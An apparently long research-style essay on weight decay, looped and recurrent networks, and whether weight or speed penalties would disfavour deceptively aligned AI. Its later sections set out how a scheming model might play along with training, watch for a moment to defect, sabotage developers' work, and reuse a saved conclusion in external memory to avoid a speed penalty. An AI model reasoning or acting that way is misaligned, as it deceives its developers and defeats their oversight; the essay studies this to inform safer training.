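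Softmax attention introduces an error of its own because it always gives some attention to every position. To put 99% of its attention on one position out of 1,000, a head must score that position about 11.5 higher than the rest. With a million positions, this lead must be about 18.4. The score comes from multiplying two sets of weights, so their combined squared norm grows roughly in proportion to the lead, or by about 60% from 1,000 positions to a million. Rounding can then remove the remaining 1% error. The extra norm depends on the length of the context, and a looped network with a short context can run for any number of passes without it.

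These calculations show that exact loops can be built with small weights, but a trained network may not contain rounding units. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that looped language models are surprisingly sensitive to the strength of weight decay. With the number of passes fixed at three, five or nine, changing only the weight decay produced relative differences of up to 53% in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Medium and strong decay did better than weak decay, though too much decay seemed to hurt performance.

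The paper suggests that the effect is stronger in looped models because small disturbances compound with every pass. This explanation fits the arithmetic above but remains a hypothesis, and models without loops also did better with medium or strong decay. If it is right, weight decay may help a network run for longer by making each pass more stable.

### Weights that can shrink for free

Normalisation causes a more basic problem for the norm. A normalisation layer undoes changes in the scale of the weights that feed it, so the norm of those weights can be close to zero whether they store one short rule or a million table entries. This weakens the norm as a measure of stored structure as well as of computation time.

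Weight decay still changes training in such a network, because it changes the effective learning rate. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent becomes twice as large in absolute terms and four times as large relative to the weights. Under Adam, which largely ignores the scale of the gradient, the relative step is about twice as large. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps these relative steps large.

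D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, 2024) argue that changes of this kind explain most of what weight decay does in practice, even in networks where normalisation doesn't exactly cancel the scale of the weights. They trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same value. The networks reached the same training loss and norm but made different numbers of errors on new images, so the loss and penalty together couldn't explain which solution training had found.

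Their explanation starts from the noise in gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing until the loss is almost zero and the noise disappears. Weight decay prevents this. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the remaining noise acts like an additional penalty,

η·σ²·‖J‖²,

where η is the learning rate, σ the strength of the noise, and J records how much the outputs change when each weight changes. In their experiments, larger values of the learning rate times the weight decay led to a smaller J. Errors on new images were lowest at an intermediate value of that product.

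This hidden penalty is closer to Jacot's measure R_lin than the plain norm is, because the penalty and R_lin both depend on how strongly each weight influences the output. But R_lin multiplies each influence by the size of the weight before summing, while the penalty squares the influences and leaves out the weights' sizes. Nobody seems to have shown that the penalty measures circuit size, and it has no separate term for serial steps.

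D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 for 50,000 updates. Weight decay slightly lowered the final training loss. It wasn't preventing memorisation, because training and test loss were almost equal even without it. They then removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate throughout training to keep the steps the same size relative to the weights. The loss followed the same course as it had with weight decay. This worked only with 32-bit numbers; in the less precise 16-bit format common in language-model training, the runs without weight decay became unstable.

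If a learning-rate schedule can reproduce weight decay's effect on the loss, the improvement gives no reason to think that weight decay produces a shorter program. The two models may still use different internal methods despite their matching losses, and 124 million parameters is small by current standards.

The grokking results are consistent with this. Varma and colleagues kept training small networks long after the networks had fitted every example, when weight decay could still move them between two complete solutions. A language model trained on most of its data only once can still reduce its training loss substantially. Selection for efficient circuits may matter more when developers repeat the same data many times.

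### The missing direct experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied weight decay and counted how many loops or tokens a model used when the number wasn't fixed in advance. The closest is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which trained language models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. It combined six strengths of weight decay, from 0.05 to 1.6, with different numbers of loops.

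With weak weight decay, larger models overfitted more, and many loops worked best when compute was plentiful. Stronger decay reduced both the overfitting and the number of loops that worked best. Extra loops still lowered the loss for a given number of stored layers, but by less.

The number of loops appears to be a setting that the researchers chose for each run, so the experiment shows which setting gave the lowest loss, not whether weight decay leads a given model to stop earlier. According to the paper, looping helps most when there is too little regularisation, because it adds computation without adding weights that can memorise the data. This advantage shrinks once weight decay controls memorisation.

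*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) counts the passes that tokens actually go through, which is the measurement a direct experiment would need. It studies looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, in which a component determines when each token can stop. Researchers often report the average stopping time implied by this component's probabilities, but the actual number of passes can differ. In one example, the average is 3.7 passes, with an 18% chance of needing all eight, so a rule that stops only once the probability of having stopped reaches 90% would run all eight.

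A direct test would be to train such models with different amounts of weight decay on a task that has a short, slow solution and a longer, fast one. If weight decay acts like a speed prior, stronger decay should reduce the number of passes at equal accuracy. If Musat's theorem also describes trained networks, the number should stay the same or rise. The only other change would be to the learning rate, which researchers would have to adjust to keep the relative step size equal, as D'Angelo and colleagues did. Otherwise, a change in the number of passes might come from different training dynamics rather than the penalty on the weights.

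## Trained networks that take many steps with the same weights

Nobody seems to have run that direct test, but researchers have trained many networks that reuse their weights for hundreds of serial steps or more. Running a trained network for longer doesn't change its weight norm, so a long run alone isn't evidence about weight decay. The theorems guarantee only that small networks of this kind exist, so a more informative question is whether training under a weight penalty produces weights that make good use of the extra steps.

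### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes in an area of 8 × 8 squares, and the harder ones require long plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with three recurrent convolutional layers that run three times per move. This gives nine layers of computation per move, and the network's internal state carries over to the next move, so the steps add up over the game. The network learned by trial and reward over two billion moves, with no built-in simulator of the game. It has 1.29 million parameters, most of them used to read out the result. A smaller version with one recurrent layer has about 298,000 fewer parameters,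 which suggests that the three recurrent layers together contain only about 450,000.

To give the network more time, the researchers showed it the first board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these thinking steps, which added 54 layers of computation, raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

The extra time improves a plan that researchers can read from the network's internal state. The state has a set of numbers for each square, and a linear formula can predict from them which way a box will leave that square. It predicts at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 moves in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network and made it wait for five moves at the start of each of 1,000 levels. Over the 15 additional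 passes, the plan predicted the network's later actions steadily better.

Bush and colleagues also edited the plan in the network's internal state, to favour the long route in levels that had a short one and a long one. Edits to the final layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The plan therefore controls the moves. The plan also appeared early in training, at about the same time as the network began to benefit from thinking steps.

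Training also led the network to make extra moves that give it more time to compute. At the start of a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the network six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles, and that its plan improved faster during circles than during other moves. Ordinary training can therefore produce weights that make a network take additional steps and use them well, even when those steps reduce its reward.

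In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the same network has small grids of weights that extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, so another path can grow. The network applies the same weights at every square and on every pass, so a path of 50 squares needs no more weights than a path of five. The looped Rule 110 network saves weights in the same way.

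### What the Sokoban weights reveal about the norm

Weight decay can't explain this planner, because the researchers barely used it. They penalised the sizes of the final action scores and of the weights in the two output layers, and Taufeeque and colleagues believe even this had "essentially no effect". Neither training recipe lists a penalty on the recurrent weights. In the 2025 study, the weights that let one path suppress competing paths reached their final pattern after 19 million moves, less than 1% of training, but their sizes kept growing.

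The network is also unlikely to be the smallest one that could do the job. It uses 20 channels to store the directions of box movements, though there are only four directions. Some of these duplicate channels keep plans for the near future separate from plans for later, in case two boxes must cross the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that others make planning faster. One convolution can move information by only one square, but duplic
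channels in several layers use more weights to let a path grow by several squares per pass, which saves time. A strong penalty on the recurrent weights might have removed some of the duplicates and left a slower planner, but nobody has tried this.

The same study contains the clearest evidence from these networks that a longer computation can need larger weights. The researchers tested the network on winding levels up to several times larger than any in training. It solved them up to 15 × 15 squares but failed at 16 × 16, however many thinking steps it had. The signal that represents a path faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the internal state by 1.2 increased their squared norm by 44% and allowed the network to solve winding levels up to 25 × 25.

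A small change in the weights can have such a large effect because it compounds at every square. In a simplified calculation, a signal that keeps 90% of its strength at each square has only 12% left after 20 squares. With weights 20% larger, the factor rises from 0.9 to 1.08, and the signal grows to 4.7 times its original strength over the same distance. In the real network, the signal still faded on much bigger levels even with the larger weights, and multiplying the weights by 1.4 made the signal change chaotically on a 40 × 40 level.

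Once the weights are large enough for a signal to keep its strength from one square to the next, the signal can travel any distance, so more steps don't require larger weights. Rounding the signal after each step would also prevent the chaotic growth. The levels used in training were small and didn't require larger weights, which is probably why the network didn't learn them. Weight decay on these kernels would also push the weights towards being just large enough for the longest paths in training.

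### Look-ahead without loops

Networks with different weights in each layer can also plan, but their number of layers limits how far. The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero can propose a move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network represents future moves internally. Changing the activations on the squares of those moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move, and some attention heads carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

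*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. The network processes more than one line of play and uses similar mechanisms for different future moves. If these mechanisms are in different layers, the network stores similar weights several times.

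Unlike the Sokoban network, the chess network does not benefit from more time. Showing it the same position again gives the same answer, because no internal state carries over from one pass to the next. To look further ahead in one pass, it must use its existing layers better or have more of them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles the network gets wrong, to test whether look-ahead fails or still works but is overridden. The answer in its title is "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". A network may therefore look ahead without using the result.

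Sokoban allows a rough comparison between the two designs. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained an untied residual network with 3.07 million parameters, over twice as many as the recurrent one. After the same amount of training, the results were:

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1.29 million | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Untied | 3.07 million | 97.9% | 59.4% |

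The untied network passes each board through about 27 convolutions in sequence, three times as many layers as the recurrent network uses for a move. But it starts from scratch at every move, while the recurrent network continues to develop its earlier plan, so part of the difference may come from memory rather than from reusing weights. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an untied network of this kind, so planning doesn't require a loop.

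### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a better test of training under a weight penalty. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained it to solve Sudokus and other grid puzzles with only two layers of weights, applied hundreds of times. TRM simplifies the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters in two networks.

TRM keeps a current answer and a separate set of numbers that works like a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times, using the question and the current answer, and then updates the answer once. It does this three times per round, so each round makes 21 passes through the network's two layers, or 42 layers of computation. The network can run up to 16 rounds, which lets it apply up to 672 layers in sequence while storing the weights for only two.

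In each round of training, the first two groups of updates run without gradients, so backpropagation covers only the last seven passes, or 14 layers. After each round, the loss compares the current answer with the correct solution. The network therefore learns to improve whatever answer it starts from, and it can do this again in the next round. During training, it can also stop early and go on to another puzzle. On the hardest Sudokus, HRM averaged fewer than two rounds per puzzle in training but ran all 16 when tested.

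A 5-million-parameter version of TRM, trained on varied copies of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. A network with 27 million parameters that predicted the whole solution in one pass solved none. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, a 7-million-parameter TRM scored 44.6%, compared with 21.0% for the larger one-pass network.

This training used substantial weight decay, set to 1.0 for Sudoku and mazes and 0.1 for ARC-AGI. Jolicoeur-Martineau used AdamW, which in its usual implementation multiplies this setting by the learning rate, here 0.0001. Each update on Sudoku therefore shrinks every weight by 0.01%. Without a gradient to counteract the decay, a weight would fall to about 37% of its original size in 10,000 updates. So even decay this strong doesn't prevent training from finding weights that work well over hundreds of layers.

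It is harder to say whether the penalty helps. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a single weight decay setting for Sudoku and compares different versions of the model:

| Version | Parameters | Layers per round | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for scratchpad and answer | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| Four stored layers, fewer repetitions | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
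| Two stored layers, fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Gradients through the last updates only | 5 million | 42 | 56.5% |

With about the same amount of computation, storing twice as many weights made the results worse. A weight penalty should also favour fewer stored weights and more repetition, but here Jolicoeur-Martineau made that choice, not the optimiser. Weight decay evidently didn't make the 10-million-parameter versions behave like the smaller one. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger versions overfit the small training set, but has no theory to support this.

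The version in the last row has as many parameters as standard TRM and runs for as many layers, and it was presumably trained with the same weight decay, but it solved 31 percentage points fewer puzzles. Weights that work over many steps were much easier to find when the gradient covered a full group of updates.

More repetition improved accuracy up to 42 layers per round, but not beyond. Models with 20, 42, 72 and 84 layers per round solved 81.9%, 87.4%, 84.2% and 85.8% of the Sudokus. These appear to be separately trained models, so the figures show which depth worked best in training, not what happens when a finished model runs for longer. Harder puzzles might benefit from more repetition.

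Since Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't report weight norms or vary the weight decay, nobody knows how close TRM is to the smallest network for its task. The norm might not be very informative anyway, because HRM's layers include normalisation, and if TRM keeps it, some weights can shrink without changing what the network computes. Researchers could start on the missing experiment with little compute by training the 5-million-parameter model with several strengths of weight decay and recording how many rounds it needs.

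### Looped language models

The same design works at a much larger scale. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes Huginn-3.5B, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens of text. It does better on reasoning tests when it loops more, up to 50 times. At 50 loops, it uses as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. It doesn't need training data that shows reasoning steps.

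The additional loops take more time and memory but add no weights. They have to run one after another, so each one adds to the running time. A Transformer also normally stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and a looped model stores a separate set for each loop. For the looped layers, 50 loops therefore need 50 times as much of this memory as one.

Extra loops stop helping at some point, and that point seems to depend on training. *Parcae* (2026) trained looped language models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, using an average of 2 to 12 loops, and tested them with up to 24. The benefit levelled off near the number of loops used in training. The loss after T loops followed the curve

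L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT),

where L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach by looping, Z sets the size of the possible improvement and z sets how quickly it arrives. If z were 0.5, for example, each loop would remove 39% of the remaining improvement. After 12 loops only about 0.25% of it would be left, so another 12 would achieve almost nothing.

Earlier studies found that small looped networks could keep improving on artificial tasks when run for more loops than in training. *Parcae* finds no such open-ended improvement in language modelling. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the effect of extra loops in current models unreliable, citing the Ouro family of looped models as an especially clear example.

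The number of stored weights does not easily explain these limits, since a model trained with 12 loops needs no more weights than a model of the same design trained with two. The weights may still differ in size. A model has to learn an update that remains useful after many repetitions, and training with two loops does not teach it what should happen on the twentieth. The network had a similar problem on the winding Sokoban levels, because it had learned to extend a plan only about as far as its training levels required.

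There is less evidence about weight decay at this scale. Medium or strong decay helped the looped models in the *LoopMTP* experiments, but those experiments fixed the number of passes, so they can't show whether stronger decay would lead a model to use more or fewer passes.

The advantage of reusing weights may also be smaller in language models than in TRM. TRM trained on 1,000 Sudokus, so extra weights mostly gave it room to memorise them. A language model also has to store facts about the world, which it can't work out by looping. Its best design may therefore need many more weights than its reasoning requires, and weight decay would act on the weights that store facts as well as those used for reasoning.

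### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, usually longer for harder problems. If a model with 60 layers writes 10,000 tokens, its computation can pass through 600,000 layers in sequence while its weights stay the same. Musat calls this kind of looping "arguably even more successful in practice" than applying a block repeatedly inside the network.

Training can teach a model to use the extra tokens well. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, learned to correct its own written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare this with the way their Sokoban network revises its plans. Rewarding success made more computation worthwhile in both cases.

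Written reasoning can also extend much further beyond its training length than the loops in *Parcae*. For example, Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku model solved puzzles that took hundreds of times as many tokens as any in its training. Two features of the experiment probably explain the difference. The model was trained on a correct search procedure written out step by step, so it learned to produce the right step however many came before. It also had to turn its internal state into symbols after every pass, which removes small numerical errors as rounding does.

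A model can still choose the wrong symbol. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that a single incorrect token can make a whole answer invalid, and gives this as a reason for letting TRM revise its complete answer instead. At an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, a chain of 10,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Long reasoning therefore also depends on noticing errors and going back. The Sokoban network learned to do this with no weight penalty on its recurrent layers.

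## The argument that deceptive reasoning costs time

A reasoning model can use the same weights for thousands of steps on a maths problem, and it could do the same to reason about its own training. A deceptively aligned model has to do some of that reasoning to see why it should behave well, while an aligned model can pursue the intended goal directly. If training favoured models that compute less, it should favour the aligned one.

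### The case for a speed penalty

In a report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano and two colleagues consider two ways a model might answer questions. It could look up the answer in its own knowledge, or it could work out what a human observer would believe and say that. Imitating the human takes more inference for every question, so a penalty on computation might favour the honest method.

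In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger extends the idea to deceptive alignment. Deceptive and non-deceptive models both have to plan how to do well in training, but a deceptive model also has to deduce that it should. Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes the computation needed for this deduction from the storage needed for a goal. A deceptive model can infer what its developers want from its general knowledge of the world while it runs, so the result appears in its activations and doesn't need to be stored in its weights. Hubinger concludes that such a model needs more computation but is no more complex.

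A 2022 post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, writes the competing models out as short programs:

| Program | What the weights store | What the model works out in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A close stand-in for the intended goal | How to achieve it |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Why it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
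| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the goal it selects |

The test could be to look for the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody is expected to factor it during training. The fast deceptive program needs more storage than the honest one and slightly more time, so a penalty on either storage or time favors the honest program. The simple deceptive program needs less storage than the honest one but more time, so which of the two is favored depends on how heavily time is penalized relative to storage.

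The post suggests that storing a useful fact usually takes less computation than deriving it again, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. It cites chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics help as much as an exponential increase in computing power. One commenter doubted that this applies to a capable planner, which might identify what training rewards with almost no extra computation, since it has to understand its surroundings anyway.

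The argument covers only models that training would select for their final properties. A model might instead acquire a bad goal early, learn about its training later and then protect the goal. The post excludes this possibility, along with models that pursue a bad goal without deception.

### How much extra reasoning?

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls deceptively aligned models schemers and summarises the debate as "schemers are favored by simplicity but disfavored by speed". A schemer has to decide to play along with training and keep checking whether it is time to stop. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, which takes further effort to plan and conceal.

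These tasks take very different amounts of time. Deciding to play along may take only a few steps. Checking for an opportunity is harder, especially if developers set traps to see whether the model will misbehave. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep staging fake opportunities. Sabotage takes the most time, but a schemer doesn't need it.

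Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much computation deceptive reasoning uses and how many parameters a simpler goal saves. Suppose a network with 1,000 layers performs at most 10,000 serial steps on each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them. The decision then uses at least 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. For the simpler goal, suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model.

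Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty too. It saves only the parameters needed to turn that concept into a goal. Carlsmith estimates their number by imagining a model that has 2⁵⁰ concepts and marks one as its goal, which takes about 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the extra reasoning uses more resources than the simpler goal saves. Both effects could be lost in the noise of training, though, and stopping training a little earlier might matter more than either.

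The calculation assumes that losing a given percentage of computation hurts about as much as losing the same percentage of parameters. Other ways of weighing the two give different answers. Under Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length, 0.1% more computation adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. Shortening the goal by one bit would outweigh that hundreds of times over. A schemer that took twice as long as an aligned model would lose only one bit. The speed argument therefore works only if the penalty grows much faster than the logarithm of time.

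### Does anyone propose the weight norm?

None of these works proposes the weight norm as the speed penalty. Hubinger's speed priors are based on circuits or running time. The 2022 post counts the steps a program takes on an average input and suggests controlling them through the number of times a network runs. Carlsmith counts serial steps.

The closest any of them comes is in Hubinger's talk, which cites evidence that trained networks resemble random networks that happen to fit the data. The random weights come from a Gaussian distribution, under which a setting θ has a probability density proportional to

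e^(−‖θ‖²/2σ²),

where σ is the typical size of a weight. The logarithm of this is a penalty on the squared norm. But Hubinger uses the result to argue that the course of training matters little, and doesn't connect it with speed.

One definition of simplicity in Carlsmith's report is the number of parameters a network uses to encode its algorithm. Unused parameters can be zero, so a weight penalty is closer to this kind of simplicity than to speed. Carlsmith also points out that the extra reasoning involved in deception might need parameters. If so, a weight penalty could still discourage deception, depending on how the network stores that reasoning.

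### Comparing the goal with the reasoning

Suppose an aligned network and a deceptive one have the same world knowledge and planner. The aligned network also stores the intended goal, which adds G to its squared norm. The deceptive network's goal is so simple that we can ignore what it adds, but the network also stores extra reasoning, which adds D to its squared norm and runs for t steps.

If the network reuses its weights, D doesn't depend on t. The penalty favours deception whenever

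D < G.

If each of Carlsmith's 50 parameters for the goal has a weight of 1, G is 50. If D is 20, the deceptive network's norm is smaller by 30, however many steps it reasons for. Adding a penalty of 1 for each of the t reasoning steps would change the condition to D + t < G, so the aligned network would have the lower total penalty if the reasoning took more than 30 steps.

Hubinger's description of deception suggests that D could be very small. The planner can already work backwards from a goal to the actions that serve it, and the model already contains information about its training. Reasoning about training might therefore require little more than running the same planner again on a different question. In that case the weight norm has the opposite effect to a speed prior, because it penalizes the weights that store the aligned model's goal but adds almost no penalty for the deceptive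 model's extra reasoning.

In an untied network, each additional serial step within a pass needs its own layer. If a step adds d to the squared norm, D is d × t, and the penalty favours deception only if

d × t < G.

Suppose each step of deceptive reasoning requires d = 8, about as much as one step of Rule 110, and the goal requires G = 50. Then six steps require less than the goal (48) and seven require more (56). Carlsmith's ten steps would require 80.

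A realistic step could require far more than this. The planner in an untied network occupies particular layers, and the network can't return to them within the same pass. If it must first plan how to treat its training and then plan how to do the task, it needs a second copy of whatever parts of the planner both jobs use. Hubinger's claim that deception takes more computation but no more complexity therefore fits networks that reuse weights better than untied ones. The aligned network may need extra weights too, because several layers might need to use the goal, and each might have to store its own way of reading it.

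The number of layers also limits deceptive reasoning. If a network has 100 layers and the task needs 95 of them in sequence, deceptive reasoning that must come first can use at most five, however small its weights are. But this limit applies to a single forward pass, so a model that writes a chain of thought can spread the reasoning over many tokens without increasing the norm of its weights.

The figures for G and D are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured either in a trained network. They would be hard to measure, because normalisation and very small weights can make the norm misleading. The inequalities show which way an ideal weight penalty would push, but actual training might barely respond to a difference of 30 in a network with a trillion weights.

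### Remembering the conclusion

A major weakness of the speed argument, according to Hubinger, is that a deceptive model may not have to repeat its reasoning every time. If the model can store which behavior is rewarded in training, the speed penalty applies only to looking it up.

If the model stores the conclusion in its weights, it has to encode the intended goal after all, which takes roughly G, the same as for the aligned model. It also needs its real goal and some way of deciding when to switch. This is the fast deceptive program, which is worse on both storage and time, according to the 2022 post. A weight penalty would also disfavour it, in both looped and untied networks.

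A model can also store less than the full goal. It might store only "do well in training", as Carlsmith suggests, and infer the details from each situation. That could take up much less than G, particularly if the intended goal is complicated. But once the conclusion that it should do well in training drives the model's behaviour, training might strengthen that conclusion directly and discard the goal that led to it. The result would be a model whose goal is only to do well in training, which is a different problem from scheming.

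A schemer can't store all of its reasoning in advance. It has to keep checking whether now is a good time to stop cooperating, because the answer depends on its current situation. The check could be brief, such as looking for one unmistakable sign, but the schemer may never see that sign, or may do a lot of useful safety work for its developers before it appears.

External memory is a more serious difficulty, because it lets a model avoid both repeating the derivation in every episode and storing the conclusion in its weights. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens working out how to treat its training, saves the conclusion in a file and reads it back in the next 1,000 episodes. The derivation then takes an average of one token per episode, plus the few tokens needed to read the file, and the weights don't change. The 2022 post accepts that there may be no effective speed prior in this case,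 and recommends avoiding memory that lasts from one episode to the next. A commenter replied that developers could still penalise thinking time per chess move or per word. That would penalise the original derivation, but the model could still reuse the result many times.

### Look-up tables and missing cases

The speed penalty has to be strong enough to discourage deceptive reasoning without also discouraging useful reasoning. An extreme penalty would produce the look-up table that Hubinger warns about, which has no hidden plan but can't answer new questions.

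Milder pressure can cause subtler failures. Hubinger imagines a model that predicts how spheres bounce in a box. During training, the spheres mostly collide with their close neighbours. With 100 spheres, a general method has to check 4,950 pairs. If each sphere has six neighbours, a faster method checks only 300, but it fails as soon as the spheres mix. A training set that includes enough mixing would remove the faster method's advantage.

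A penalty on the weight norm could favour either method. If the network stores one collision rule and reuses it for each pair it checks, the rule adds to the norm only once. The local method also needs weights to pick out the neighbours, so the general method probably has the smaller norm. If the network has separate weights for each pair, the general method needs 4,950 copies of the rule and the local method needs 300. A weight penalty would then favour the local method, as would a penalty on total computation.

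Look-up tables aren't always the fastest solution, though. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that a circuit can check whether a number is odd by reading the last digit of its binary form, which takes less depth than finding an entry in a large table. The commenter proposed also counting the length of the wires, which would make huge tables slow because signals take longer to cross them. The objection is weaker for tasks that need a lot of serial reasoning, where a table would be shallower than a general method.

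Hubinger also compares these penalties with the brain, which has a lot of local memory but runs slowly. A brain can therefore store a lot easily, but long chains of serial computation take it a long time. A looped network under weight decay has the opposite constraints, since storing more increases the penalty while computing for longer adds little to it. Human learning is therefore some evidence that a preference for speed is compatible with general ability, but little evidence about what weight decay does.

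### When the fastest solution contains a search

A penalty on computation applies to the whole model, but the model might itself search for an algorithm and then use the one it finds. The fastest way to search is usually to look for an algorithm that is easy to find, which may not be the one that runs fastest. In *Are Minimal Circuits Deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit for a task could lead to deception in this way.

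For example, suppose the inner search tries programs in order of length. One program that works is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, and another is 30 bits long and takes 100 steps. To reach the shorter one, the search tests about a million candidates for up to 1,000 steps each, or about a billion steps. To reach the longer one, it tests about a billion candidates for up to 100 steps each, or about 100 billion steps. Accepting the slower program therefore saves time overall, unless the model will run it more than about 100 million times.

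An inner search like this is biased towards simple algorithms. If deceptive algorithms are simpler than aligned ones, a speed prior on the whole model could therefore lead to a deceptive algorithm inside it. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Carlsmith thinks the difference in simplicity is tiny. The 2022 post also expresses some doubt about Hubinger's proof. Hubinger adds that the problem may not be specific to speed, since the simplest search need not look for the simplest algorithm.

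Replacing the speed penalty with a weight penalty probably makes this problem worse in a looped network. A program that tries one candidate after another can be very short and still run for an extremely long time, so a looped network can store it in few weights. An untied network would have to test the candidates in successive layers or in parallel units, and each test within a pass would need its own weights unless the architecture shares them. The norm of its weights would therefore limit how many candidates it could test in a pass.

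Hubinger once saw circuit size as the most promising speed prior, because it doesn't require choosing how to weigh running time against program length. A prior based on a program's running time also needs a term for its length, since running time alone can't define a probability distribution. Circuit size already includes a kind of description length. By 2024, however, Hubinger no longer thought that a circuit prior would get rid of deceptive alignment.

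### A circuit whose running time never changes

A more basic objection is that training a neural network doesn't involve a choice between fast and slow programs. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the reasons for expecting schemers at all. In the online discussion of the essay, Hubinger defended arguments based on description length and circuit size. One of the two writers replied that deep learning searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, not over programs or circuits of different lengths, so speed priors and circuit priors don't apply.

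Hubinger answered that the theory is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* describes how that could work, treating parameter settings as programs for a computer with limited time. If every program is 100 bits long and a simple hypothesis fixes only 20 of them, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it. A hypothesis that fixes 30 bits has about a thousand times fewer. Random choice among programs of equal length therefore still favours simple hypotheses. *Deep learning as program synthesis* similarly proposes that training succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms.

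These answers defend a preference for simplicity but not one for speed, because all the programs have the same time limit and a program gains nothing by finishing early. The objection therefore seems right about running time for a single pass through an untied network. An aligned network and a deceptive one take equally long because both run every layer. The objection is less convincing about circuit size, because some weights in a network of fixed size can be zero, and a weight penalty favors this.

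Extra reasoning can still hurt a model when its running time is fixed. If a network uses ten layers to work out how to behave in training, it can't use those layers for the task unless the two jobs can run in parallel. Carlsmith distinguishes this effect from any built-in preference for speed. If the task needs every layer, the deceptive network will do worse, and ordinary training will select against it even without a penalty for longer computation. The effect disappears if the network has layers to spare.

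Belrose and Pope suggest another reason why depth might matter. Deep networks often behave like collections of shallower ones, and scheming seems to require chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard for a shallow network. This argument concerns the steps available in one pass, but a model that can write down each step doesn't need to fit the whole chain into its layers.

Looping and chain of thought both weaken the fixed-runtime objection because they let the weights help determine when the model stops, even though the number of parameters remains fixed. Two models of the same size can take very different amounts of time to answer the same question, so training could in principle select the faster one. Developers would have to add this speed prior to the training objective. If they reward only correct answers and set a generous token limit, a schemer can reason for another thousand tokens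 without losing any reward.

### Charging for steps directly

The 2022 post proposes controlling the number of times a network runs. Developers would start with a small number, train the network, and raise the number only if performance was poor. At the smallest number that works, an honest model should have just enough time to do the task, while a simple deceptive one would run out.

A limit on passes works best if all inputs are about equally hard. If the hardest input needs 16 passes and an easy one needs four, a limit of 16 leaves 12 spare passes on the easy input. A schemer could use those to reason about its training, and save the conclusion if it has somewhere to keep it. A penalty for every pass would apply to easy inputs too. Hubinger draws this distinction between limiting the maximum time and reducing the average.

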